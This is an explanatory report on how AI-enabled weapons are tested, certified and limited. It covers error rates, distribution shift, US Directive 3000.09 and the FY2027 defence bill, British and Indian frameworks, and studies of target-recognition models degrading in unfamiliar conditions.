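# Testing, certification and behavioural limits for AI-enabled weapons

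## What does it mean to base weapons rules on how the AI behaves?

An AI-enabled weapon is a weapon, or a system that guides the use of force, that needs a trained machine-learning model to do its job. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) gives examples including Russian and Ukrainian drones that find targets themselves, Israeli software that classifies people and objects, and the Maven Smart System, which American forces reportedly used to identify priority targets in Iran in 2026.

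Most rules that governments and campaigners have proposed for AI-enabled weapons concern human judgement and control, meaning the part that people must play in the use of force. States disagree on the wording and on how much it demands. A smaller group of proposals is based on things that people can measure or check on the machine itself, such as how often the model mistakes a tractor for a tank, what terrain it was tested in, and which actions it must never take, however well it scored in testing.

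### Radar homing and trained models

Machines have chosen their own targets for decades. In the late 1980s, Israel fielded the Harpy, a loitering munition. This type of drone searches an area and destroys itself by striking a target, and the Harpy searches only for radars. Engineers specified in advance which signals count, and the drone homes in on a source that matches. The Patriot air-defence system and the Aegis system on American warships also run on written rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, concedes in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that such systems have caused tragic accidents. But a given input produced a given output for reasons engineers could trace, so investigators could read the logic afterwards.

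A trained model learns its rule from examples instead of following one that a person wrote. Developers collect a large set of images, label each one ("tank", "lorry", "empty field") and run them through a network of adjustable numbers. Where the output disagrees with the label, a training algorithm adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. After many passes, the network can turn a new image into a score for each label. Even the developers may be unable to tell whether the score for "tank" depends on the turret, the tracks, or the mud that happened to surround most of the tanks in the training set.

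South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile, for example, can lock on to a fixed target without the operator in an emergency, using an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 image frames. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) calculate that this many frames would make a little over nine hours of film at cinema speed, or 3.7 hours at 60 frames per second. They doubt that this is enough for a weapon that kills the people inside vehicles. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the developers probably chose their stills with care (as Wood and colleagues acknowledge), while neighbouring frames of a film are nearly identical. The variety of terrain, weather and camouflage in the frames matters more than the number of frames, and can't be inferred from it.

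Coverage matters because of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it encounters in use. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead imagery of Houston, which would do badly on imagery of Russia or Germany. A classifier still returns a score for an unfamiliar image, and that score can be high even when the classification is wrong. A radar-homing drone can also fail, but its designers can usually list the signals that would fool it.

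### Weapons that attack and software that advises

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human action. The definition does not require AI. The Harpy meets it. Some people also count landmines, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun's 2025 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

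Diplomats have taken the same technology-neutral approach. On 4 September 2026, after years of talks, a group of governmental experts meeting under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems. It covers any combination of weapons and technological components capable of identifying, selecting and lethally engaging a target without an operator's intervention. The lawyer Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the word "capable", read literally, could extend the description to a sensor or an analysis program just because its output might one day feed an autonomous attack. The description also covers both a 1980s radar-hunting weapon and a drone with a neural network, although they pose very different problems for testers.

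A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or courses of action to a human who decides. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish these systems from autonomous weapons by how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something stops it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only when a person believes the output and acts on it. That safeguard is weaker than it appears, because people tend to accept a machine's output when they should question it, a tendency known as automation bias.

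Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who formerly worked on this policy at the Pentagon, and Lauren Kahn argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that decision-support systems are not weapon systems, since humans choose whether to pass a recommended target on to those who hold the weapons. This describes the chain of command correctly. But the same classifier, with the same error rate, could steer a drone or put a marker on an analyst's screen, and some equipment can switch roles. The Patriot, for example, has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does.

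### A drone that hunts armoured vehicles

Take a loitering munition that searches an area for armoured vehicles. An operator draws a box on a map and launches the drone, which flies there and circles. Its camera picks up vehicles, and the onboard model gives each one a score between 0 and 1 for "armoured vehicle". The drone dives on an object that scores above a cut-off, say 0.9. If the enemy has jammed the radio link, nobody can call it back.

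Most of this already exists. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 study by Ingvild Bode and Thomas Watts that counted at least 24 models of loitering munition across 16 countries. The paper reports that their targets have widened from radars to armoured vehicles and even individual people, and that governments and makers are often vague about whether anyone has used the autonomous modes in battle. Autonomy is attractive in large part because jamming can cut a weapon's link to its operator. Horowitz, in the ChinaTalk interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, described Ukrainian weapons that lose their data link in the last kilometre and carry on to a target, perhaps one from a library of permitted types.

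The model in the example can make two kinds of error. It can miss a real target, when an armoured vehicle in plain view scores below the cut-off (a false negative), or it can flag a civilian vehicle, such as a tractor or a bus, that scores above it (a false positive). The miss rate is the share of armoured vehicles that the model fails to flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of civilian vehicles that it flags. Raising the cut-off makes false alarms rarer and misses more common, so a developer can improve either rate by worsening the other. A claim of "95% accuracy" is therefore close to useless unless it gives the two rates separately.

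How dangerous the drone is depends on the mix of vehicles in the box as well as on the two error rates. Suppose it misses 10% of armoured vehicles and flags 1% of civilian ones. In a box with 10 armoured vehicles and 40 civilian ones, it will on average flag 9 armoured vehicles and 0.4 civilian ones, so about 4% of the vehicles it flags are civilian. If the box is moved to a busier district with 10 armoured vehicles and 400 civilian ones, the same model with the same error rates will on average flag 4 civilian vehicles, about 31% of all those it flags.

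AI-enabled weapons can also fail for reasons other than recognition errors. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, recounts how a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a gas station. It flew without a link to its operators, steering itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip, failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. On that account, the recognition model may have made no error, and a limit on false alarms would not have saved anyone.

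### Three kinds of rule

Governments could regulate such a drone in three ways, and most real policies mix them.

A process rule requires certain steps before a weapon enters service. One common requirement is a legal review, in which a state checks before adopting a weapon that its forces can use it lawfully. Another is test and evaluation, in which a military uses trials and analysis to judge whether a system works as intended. Compliance with process rules is easy to verify because the steps leave signed records. But a ministry can complete every step and still buy a bad drone, unless the rule also specifies what the reviewers must find.

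A performance rule sets a reliability threshold, which is the highest failure rate it allows, and the statistical confidence required. For the drone, the rule might allow no more than one false alarm per 1,000 civilian vehicles, shown with 95% confidence. This figure means little without an operating envelope, the stated conditions (terrain, weather, targets, enemy behaviour) for which an authority has tested and approved the weapon. Certification is an authorised body's formal finding that the system meets the requirements within that envelope.

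A behavioural limit forbids certain conduct however well the weapon scores in tests. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, proposes several in its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), including limits on the types of target and on the duration, scale and geographic scope of an operation. ARI wants Congress to guarantee humans at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for time-critical defences. Behavioural limits differ in how much they depend on the model. Enforcing "never fly for more than 30 minutes" requires a clock and enforcing "never leave the search box" requires reliable navigation, but enforcing "never strike a bus" requires a model that recognises buses, so compliance again depends on the model's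 false-alarm rate.

### Why human control is hard to test

Campaigners for new law usually ask for "meaningful human control", while US policy calls for "appropriate levels" of human judgement over the use of force. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that the US government opposes the campaigners' phrase because it implies closer supervision than many existing precision-guided weapons get. In the US view, a commander exercises judgement by authorising the mission and an operator does so by launching the weapon, even if the weapon cannot then be recalled, as may be the case with a radar-guided missile.

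The jammed drone meets that standard, but not for anyone who thinks control includes being able to stop an attack. Both sides could agree on every fact about the drone, including how many tractors it hit, and still disagree about whether it passes, so no trial could settle the question.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) tries to put numbers on the principle. It scores control on five dimensions: how well a state understands the system (weight 0.25), predicts its actions (0.25), can override it in real time (0.30), has time to intervene (0.10) and can audit it afterwards (0.10). If each dimension runs from 0 to 1, and the jammed drone gets 1 for understanding, prediction and audit and 0 for the other two, it scores 0.60. If 0.20 of the weight moves from override to prediction, the same drone scores 0.80. The weights are illustrative, and the search behind them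 found no published study that had elicited relative weights for these dimensions, so a pass mark on such a scale would depend on personal judgment.

A person's presence does not prove much either. Simmons-Edler and colleagues complained in 2024 that "human-in-the-loop" had come to cover an operator who presses a "go" button with little insight into what the weapon is doing. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) similarly concludes that, for AI agents in command posts, the promise of oversight rests on an operator's presence, without evidence that the operator oversees anything, until testers have suitable criteria. Researchers can measure parts of the principle, such as how often people reject a wrong recommendation, but they cannot measure "meaningful" until someone decides which parts count and how much.

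### The case for rules grounded in behaviour

In 2025 a group of mostly Harvard researchers, with a co-author at the US Army War College, made this complaint at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue that governments wrote their policies for rule-based weapons and have extended them to trained models, which fail differently. They fear errors in unfamiliar surroundings, decisions that operators cannot audit, and escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that neither side may have intended. They also fear for their own field, because a government that cannot tell which civilian research matters to its weapons may restrict all of it.

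They would apply enhanced oversight to any military system that meets two criteria:

1. The system needs machine learning in order to function, and the learning brings risks of its own: the model may take the wrong thing for a target, escalate in ways that nobody foresaw, drift away from its tested behaviour once in service, or do worse in surroundings unlike its training data.
2. At least one capability that depends on machine learning contributes to decisions or advice on lethal force, with some degree of autonomy, whether or not a human oversees it.

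The armour-hunting drone meets both criteria. The Harpy fails the first, and software that predicts engine repairs fails the second. A decision-support system that nominates targets also meets both. Including such systems is probably the criteria's most useful effect, since definitions built on "full autonomy" leave them out. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call the criteria behaviour-based, but this is generous, because an official could apply both without running a trial. One depends mainly on how engineers built the system, and the other on what job it does. The criteria can be used to identify which weapons need measuring, but the proposal leaves the required error rate for later.

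The same paper finds three established positions too vague to regulate how AI-enabled weapons behave. Humanitarian campaigners ask for meaningful human control, or a ban, but don't give measurable criteria for control in fast or distributed operations. People worried about artificial general intelligence concentrate on future systems, and thresholds such as "superhuman learning" exclude nearly every system now in service. Defence ministries rely on "appropriate human judgment" but rarely define how much judgement is enough or how to assess a model that keeps learning. The paper proposes keeping these principles and attaching tests to them, including task-specific benchmarks, stress tests in changed conditions and monitoring after deployment.

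States should ban AI from nuclear launch decisions and ban AI systems that command human soldiers. They should develop international validation standards, including performance thresholds for changed conditions, through a voluntary consortium. They should also clarify when civilian models, data, computing facilities and researchers become lawful military targets. Universities and companies should publicly declare where they draw the line between civilian and military research.

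Only the recommendation on validation standards is a performance rule. The two bans are behavioural limits, and the last two proposals protect researchers and infrastructure more than they constrain weapons. In summarising the ban on AI commanders, the paper still calls for command decisions to stay under "meaningful human control", a phrase it criticises as undefined.

The evidence is also too thin to justify the confident tone. A central example is a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. The two works cited for it are a study of how drivers understand automated cars faced with a malicious stop sign, and an essay on the theory of AI errors. It is well established that machine learning models can fail in conditions that differ from their training data, but neither work is a weapons trial.

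### Is existing policy enough?

Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the US directive on autonomy in weapons in 2023, thinks the tools already exist. He argues that the directive gathers requirements that apply to every weapon, which must work as intended with minimal failures and allow its users to comply with the law. He says the seeker in an AI-guided missile "is now smarter" than the one in today's radar-guided missile, but the developer must still prove that it works. He expects developers to do this first for weapons used against ships and aircraft, where the battlefield is "cleaner", and much later for an autonomous tank. He and Kahn are wary of a Senate draft with dozens of pages of detailed rules on military AI.

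Horowitz is closer to Simmons-Edler and colleagues than the rhetoric suggests. He also wants proof of performance before fielding, and his rule of thumb about clean battlefields is in effect a claim about operating envelopes. They disagree about whether a general demand that weapons "work as intended" will make testers look for the failures peculiar to trained models. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that the directive leaves terms such as a "substantial" model update undefined. Human Rights Watch says that militaries are fielding AI before anyone has reliably and independently evaluated it. If that is right, even a sound written requirement gives little protection. The armour-hunting drone is an awkward case for Horowitz's side, because its targets share roads and farmyards with civilian traffic.

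### Bans that do not wait for test results

Other critics hold that some weapons should be illegal however well they score. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. Simmons-Edler and colleagues mistakenly place it among those who want a blanket ban, but the organisation says it does not seek to prohibit all autonomous weapons, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August. The UN Secretary-General joined its call for a treaty on these lines, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

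Test results are relevant to only one of the two bans, the one on unpredictable weapons. The ICRC (2022) calls a weapon unpredictable if its users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain its effects, and trials can help show at least whether those effects are predictable. The ban on targeting people rests partly on an ethical objection that would apply even to a perfectly accurate weapon. An ICRC expert quoted by JURIST objects that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". The ICRC (2026) also gives practical reasons for the ban, warning that these weapons could strike wounded or surrendering soldiers, whom the law protects, and that police forces might adopt them.

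Another objection concerns who is to blame when civilians die. Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the Zaporizhzhia deaths, given that the operators chose a category of target and no particular victim. A performance rule makes this question more pressing, because a drone that meets a threshold of one false alarm in 1,000 will, with enough use, kill civilians while complying with the rule, and the operator may then use the certificate as a defence. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants a treaty with enforceable duties on states and liability for the companies that build the systems.

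The ICRC's proposed bans would probably not cover the armour-hunting drone, because it attacks vehicles, even though people sit in them. The ICRC would also limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, which includes armoured vehicles but not requisitioned lorries. The drone's makers would still have to show that a commander can predict what it will hit in the area where it will fly.

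## What testing do national rules require today?

If the US Army wanted to buy the armour-hunting drone, the main rule would be Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It is internal policy, so a defense secretary can change it without a vote in Congress. The 2023 version was still in force in July 2026, when Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) described its approval chain in *The NDAA*.

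### Two approvals before the drone reaches a unit

Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon twice. Before formal development, the drone needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking American military officer. Before the Army can use it in operations, it needs a second approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

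At the first approval, the drone exists mostly on paper, so the officials review its design and the plans for testing it. The drone must be able to finish its attack within the time and area its operator intended, or else break off or ask for new instructions. The developers also need a plan for trials in realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures. At the second approval, the officials want test results and evidence that crews understand the drone and that its safety features work.

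The directive requires only that test results meet a standard suited to the consequences of an unintended engagement. A drone that might hit civilians should therefore face harder tests than one that might hit only a buoy. The directive does not specify a failure rate, confidence level or minimum number of trials.

The service that buys a weapon does set numerical performance requirements for it. For the drone, these might include a detection rate at a given range. The figures differ from weapon to weapon, and the public seldom sees them. The Army has an obvious reason to set a strict limit on missed tanks. The directive requires designers to account for the risk to things that are not targets, but the Army could meet that requirement with either a numerical limit on false alarms for civilian vehicles or a written paragraph with no numbers.

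Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, though they still go through ordinary testing and a legal review. These include operator-supervised defences that shoot down incoming missiles when an attack is too fast or too large for people to handle, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. If a soldier picks a tank on a screen and the drone then homes in on it by itself, the drone is semi-autonomous, provided it has no mode in which it chooses targets itself. It may still use the same recognition model, with the same weaknesses, as a drone that chooses its own targets.

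The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for an "urgent military need" if one of the reviewing officials asks. Congress has not tried to stop these waivers, but a law passed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to report them, as Basumallik and colleagues explain. The Pentagon must send the congressional defence committees an unclassified notice within 30 days, identifying the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its duration. Earlier laws require a briefing whenever the Pentagon changes the directive, and annual reports until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

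### What the lawyers check

States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, must decide whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The UK is one of them. The United States has not joined but reviews its weapons under its own policy, with a preliminary review before development and another review before fielding.

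The lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military target. They read a description of the weapon, an account of how forces mean to use it, and whatever test results the developers supply, but they don't run their own trials.

This works reasonably well for an artillery shell, whose scatter varies little between countries. For the drone, the answer to the third question depends on a false-alarm rate that changes with terrain, weather and traffic. A lawyer who has seen results from forests can reasonably approve the drone for use in forests, but only if the test report recorded the terrain. The law sets no acceptable error rate, so the lawyer has to decide whether the rate is low enough. Since governments rarely publish these reviews, outsiders cannot tell how lawyers have handled such cases.

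### A smaller office to check the testers

The manufacturer tests the drone first. The Army office in charge of the purchase then runs developmental tests, which are engineering trials to see whether the drone meets its specification. After that, a separate Army test organisation runs operational tests, in which ordinary soldiers use the drone in conditions meant to resemble combat. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 so that somebody outside the services would check their results. The office approves test plans for the programmes it oversees and reports to Congress.

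In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support, for an expected saving of more than $300 million a year. He argued that some of its work was redundant. The budget request for fiscal 2027 went further and proposed cutting its money by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Spending on the weapons themselves is going the other way: the Pentagon's portfolio for autonomy and AI stood at $13.4 billion in fiscal 2026, a figure reported by Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*

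Hegseth's complaint has some merit, because the services employ their own operational testers. But those testers answer to the chiefs of the service that wants the weapon. Any harm from the cuts will be hard to see, since the office's reports are the main public record of how American weapons perform in trials.

### What the Senate committee wanted in June 2026

Congress sets defence policy each year in the National Defense Authorization Act. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 to advance its fiscal 2027 draft, as Inside Unmanned Systems reported in *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. The draft would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law, so a defence secretary could not change those parts alone.

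The draft also specifies what "appropriate levels of human judgment" should require of a weapon's design. According to the Arms Control Association, operators must be able to supervise the weapon and to intervene or end its attack. The weapon must also have a fail-safe that allows manual control, send its controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of its target-selection data and logic. The draft would also ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon and set up a repository of incidents.

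The record-keeping rule would be useful after an accident like the one in Zaporizhzhia. The armour-hunting drone could store each image, the model's score for it, the cut-off and the model version, and transmit them before impact or whenever it had a link. The "logic" would be harder to record, because the data would show that an object scored 0.93 for "armoured vehicle" but not why.

The operational test office would have to make sure that these weapons function "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". Such adversaries change their behaviour after seeing a weapon work. Once a drone has destroyed a few tanks, for example, enemy crews may weld farm machinery to the turrets or park inside barns. A fixed library of test images, however large, cannot reproduce these changes. The testers need people to play the enemy, with freedom and time to keep trying new tactics.

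Most of this text comes from a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. Part comes from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which is meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, Cronkite News, 2026). The Coons-Reed bill closely follows the directive's list of things to check but changes who checks them.

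| | Directive 3000.09 | Coons-Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before development | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman | Under secretary for research and engineering |
| Approval before fielding | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman | Under secretary for research and engineering, after consulting the vice chairman |
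| Waivers | Deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need | Under secretary for research and engineering can waive the updated legal review during a conflict or for a compelling national interest |
| Numerical failure threshold | None | None |

Under the Coons-Reed bill, the under secretary for policy, whose staff consider civilian harm and foreign reactions, would no longer take part in either approval. The bill would also loosen the rules on waivers. The original 2012 directive allowed no waiver of the legal review, but the bill would let one official waive the updated review for more than a year in wartime, when the Army would most want to use the drone.

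The bill would also require personnel to "consistently monitor" AI-enabled autonomous weapons and to keep a means of switching them off. A drone that keeps flying after the enemy has jammed its link would meet neither requirement. The defence secretary could exempt a weapon that nobody continuously monitors after finding it safer and more reliable for its intended use than approved alternatives under continuous human supervision. The secretary would then have to notify the defence committees in Congress, and any one of them could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days.

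This exemption is the closest the bill comes to a performance rule. It requires a comparison rather than a numerical threshold, and the comparison could be demanding. To qualify, the Army would have to show that the drone hits fewer civilian vehicles than, for example, a drone with a human pilot, in the same area and against the same enemy. The bill doesn't specify how large the difference must be or how much evidence would establish it, but it creates a working group to issue safety standards, which could set these figures later.

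The bill would give the test office many more duties, which would apply whichever purchasing route a weapon takes and whether or not the office already oversees the programme. They include analysing unexpected behaviour, testing cyber defences, and confirming that developers can quickly reprogram a model that misbehaves. With 46 people and a third of its former budget, the office could not do this work itself for every drone and would probably have to rely on data from the services.

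### The December compromise

House and Senate negotiators published an agreed text of the FY2027 defence authorisation bill on 8 December 2026, drawing on the Senate committee's bill and the version the House passed on 22 July (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). It was not yet law. *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) reported that evening that the House Rules Committee planned to take up the 4,110-page bill the next day, while the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including stopgap government funding. Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year since 1961, so some version is likely to become law.

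The compromise, titled the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, keeps a section from the Senate committee's bill on an alternative test pathway for designated programmes, and a House plan for regional test hubs and a central repository of test facilities. The House Armed Services Committee said the repository would cover government, university and company sites, so that the military could test new technology more efficiently. The compromise also has a section on the operational test office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports, and another on autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels.

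The procurement and testing titles of the compromise do not contain the Senate's rules on supervision, termination and target-selection records. This does not show that the negotiators dropped the rules, because those titles of the committee's own bill, *Senate Bill 4784*, did not contain them either. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, had urged Congress in October to include robust guardrails on military AI in the final act. The House had taken a lighter approach and told the Pentagon to update its own policy on autonomous weapons. Until the president signs a bill, the armour-hunting drone has to satisfy the directive as it stands.

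### The case for speed

While Congress debated, the Pentagon pushed to move faster. In a strategy memo of 9 January 2026, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that the danger of moving too slowly outweighs "the risks of imperfect alignment". In July, *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Hegseth had ordered a single manager for uncrewed systems who reports directly to the Pentagon's leadership. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters.

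The Autonomous Warfare Command is due to begin work by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a plan to send the president a choice of commander by 7 January. According to the Pentagon memo, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not legislate in time.

The people behind this push have a serious argument. Cheap drones can destroy equipment that costs far more, so the side that builds and adapts them fastest can win "the cost exchange" described in the memo. Hegseth compares them to the English longbows that beat armoured French knights at Agincourt in 1415. Even ARI, which wants tighter rules, accepts that jamming is a strong military reason to let a weapon act alone. Software can also sort more sensor data than any staff of analysts, which can help a commander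 understand the battlefield sooner and act before the enemy does. Waiting for approvals also leaves soldiers doing dangerous jobs that machines might have done.

Some in Congress share Hegseth's impatience. In its explanatory statement on the 2027 defence spending bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee complained of "the lagging pace of acquisitions and procurement of innovative technologies". *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) found members of both chambers worried that the Pentagon had failed to use the flexible buying powers it already had.

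These arguments show that autonomy is useful, but they give much weaker support to the claim that testing delays it. Field's account suggests that ordinary bureaucracy causes much of the delay. Jamming is also a reason to test, because a drone that nobody can recall has to act correctly without human help. Cheap weapons are also cheap to test, since an army that buys drones by the thousand can afford to crash a few hundred on a range, which it could never do with fighter jets.

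ARI adds that a requirement Congress could easily impose before a weapon enters service becomes hard to impose afterwards, because units come to depend on the weapon and suppliers lobby for it. The Senate committee's bill may have made the problem worse. It would allow a robotics command much like Hegseth's, and according to PolicyRisk's summary, its commander would be the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems. The officer responsible for fielding drones quickly would therefore also decide whether they work.

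### Good test guidance in the wrong place

A programme office that wants to test its AI properly still has to find out how. Lugo and Davis examined this problem for the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's standard route for buying software. Under the pathway, a team plans the programme and then releases updates in short cycles. Lugo and Davis followed two invented programmes through the written rules, because waiting for real ones to succeed or fail would have taken years.

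Lugo and Davis examined how the rules applied to two systems. The first, "Targeting AI", is a decision-support system that combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human. The second, an ordinary program that works out fuel-efficient flight plans, served as a control. If the rules were adequate for the flight planner but not for Targeting AI, the cause was probably something specific to machine learning. For each of five concerns, Lugo and Davis checked whether the rules specified what a programme office should do, and coded the guidance as explicit, partial or absent.

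Testing was the only concern rated "explicit". The other four (data, cybersecurity and traceability, management after release, and human oversight) were rated "partial". For example, no rule clearly required the office to record which version of the training data had produced the model in the field. After a bad targeting recommendation, investigators might be unable to tell whether poisoned data or a software bug had caused it.

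Despite the good mark for testing, the core instructions cover test plans and automated testing only in general terms. Separate guidance from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office covers how to judge a model whose results vary and how to map the conditions in which it works. A team that overlooks this guidance may test Targeting AI like the flight planner, by checking that set inputs give the expected outputs. Lugo and Davis recommend adding an AI branch to the pathway and writing the missing steps into the documents that every programme must produce.

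One author did all the coding, because only he had worked in defence acquisition, so nobody knows whether a second expert would have given the same marks. The study also covers only the planning phase, and its findings may not apply to autonomous weapons. It describes what the documents contain, so it can't show how many offices find and follow the supplementary guidance. Interviewing a dozen programme managers would be a better way to find that out than reading more of the rules. The Senate committee seems to share the general worry, since its bill would have withheld some funds until the Pentagon reported on the software pathway and revised its implementation.

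A December 2025 law requires a common method for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses. Performance standards and testing procedures are due by June 2027, and assessments of the major systems by January 2028. Congress let the Pentagon choose the thresholds. Basumallik and colleagues find this understandable, because a figure in a statute can go out of date and is hard to change. They are more troubled that a system must have at least 500 users a year to count as major. A targeting tool used by 40 analysts in one headquarters could have too few users to qualify but still influence thousands of strikes.

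### Britain and India

The UK Ministry of Defence published its main AI rulebook, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936), in November 2024. It covers all military AI, from office software to weapons, so it would apply to both a British version of Targeting AI and a British armour-hunting drone. That is an advantage over Directive 3000.09, which is about weapons and barely covers software that advises people. Under JSP 936, each part of the ministry must name a senior officer responsible for AI, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. Throughout a system's life, teams must collect evidence that it is reliable, robust and secure.

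JSP 936 sets no numerical failure threshold. Each British team defines what "reliable" means for its own system and defends that choice to whoever approves the project. This suits a rulebook that has to cover both a payroll program and a missile, but two teams could choose very different error limits for similar drones and both comply.

India launched its framework, Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, in October 2024. It sets out five principles for developers and evaluators to use in judging military AI: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. The announcement described evaluation criteria but gave no maximum error rate, and the five principles alone do not limit how many tractors the drone may misidentify. India has not joined Additional Protocol I, so the protocol does not oblige it to review the drone's legality. This makes the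 technical evaluation more important.

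## How much worse do targeting models perform in unfamiliar conditions?

No national rule described so far sets a maximum failure rate, so it matters a great deal how badly models fail when conditions change. In a group of 2026 studies, recognition models lost between about a tenth and three-quarters of their score when researchers changed the scene, the viewing angle or the camouflage. Most lost far more than a tenth. The studies used civilian vehicles, landmines and photographs of military vehicles, because armies rarely release combat images. The only public figures for military systems are a few from generals, reporters and manufacturers.

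### Models that recognise the ground instead of the vehicle

A training algorithm keeps any pattern that helps to separate the labels, such as mud around tanks. A model that relies on mud will do well on more images from the same field, but it may fail when a tank drives onto snow, because the mud is absent or now associated with something else.

In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) measured how much recognition models rely on the background in synthetic-aperture radar (SAR) images, which can be collected at night and in any weather. One test used MSTAR, a public American collection from the 1990s that shows ten types of military vehicle. A modern neural network classified 99.1% of the test images correctly. Shaya then blanked out the centre of every image, including the vehicle, leaving only a thin frame of ground, and retrained the network. It still identified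 the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

Shaya next used a newer collection of 40 types of civilian vehicle, training the network on two simple scenes (sandstone and bare soil) and testing it on scenes of a factory area, a city and woodland. Accuracy fell from 96.8% on the training scenes to 22.8% on the new ones. When Shaya masked the outer part of each image, leaving only a square around the vehicle, accuracy on the new scenes was 30.8%. The background had therefore caused some of the errors, but removing most of it recovered only 8 percentage points. Some of the remaining loss may also come from the background, since roughly two-thirds of the square around a typical vehicle was still ground.

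Accuracy also depends on the viewing angle. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) explains that even a small change of angle can alter which parts of a vehicle dominate the radar image. Shaya varied how steeply the radar looked down and kept the number of training images fixed. Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83% and 89% at that angle. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over two or three angles did not help, although it might with much more data. A supplier's claim to have trained on "many angles" therefore means little unless the supplier also gives the number of images and the largest gap between angles.

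### New places seen from the air

A drone's model has to find a vehicle in a wide picture before classifying it. Researchers usually score this task by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100. The score rises when a detector finds more of the real objects, draws boxes around them more accurately and raises fewer false alarms, so a score of 50 does not mean that it found half the vehicles.

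Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, trained a vehicle detector on thermal images from three collections of drone footage (*RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, 2026). The detector scored 63.3 on test images from the same collections, 50.8 on a fourth collection with a similar view, and 25.6 on a fifth, which drones had filmed from only 5 to 20 metres up.

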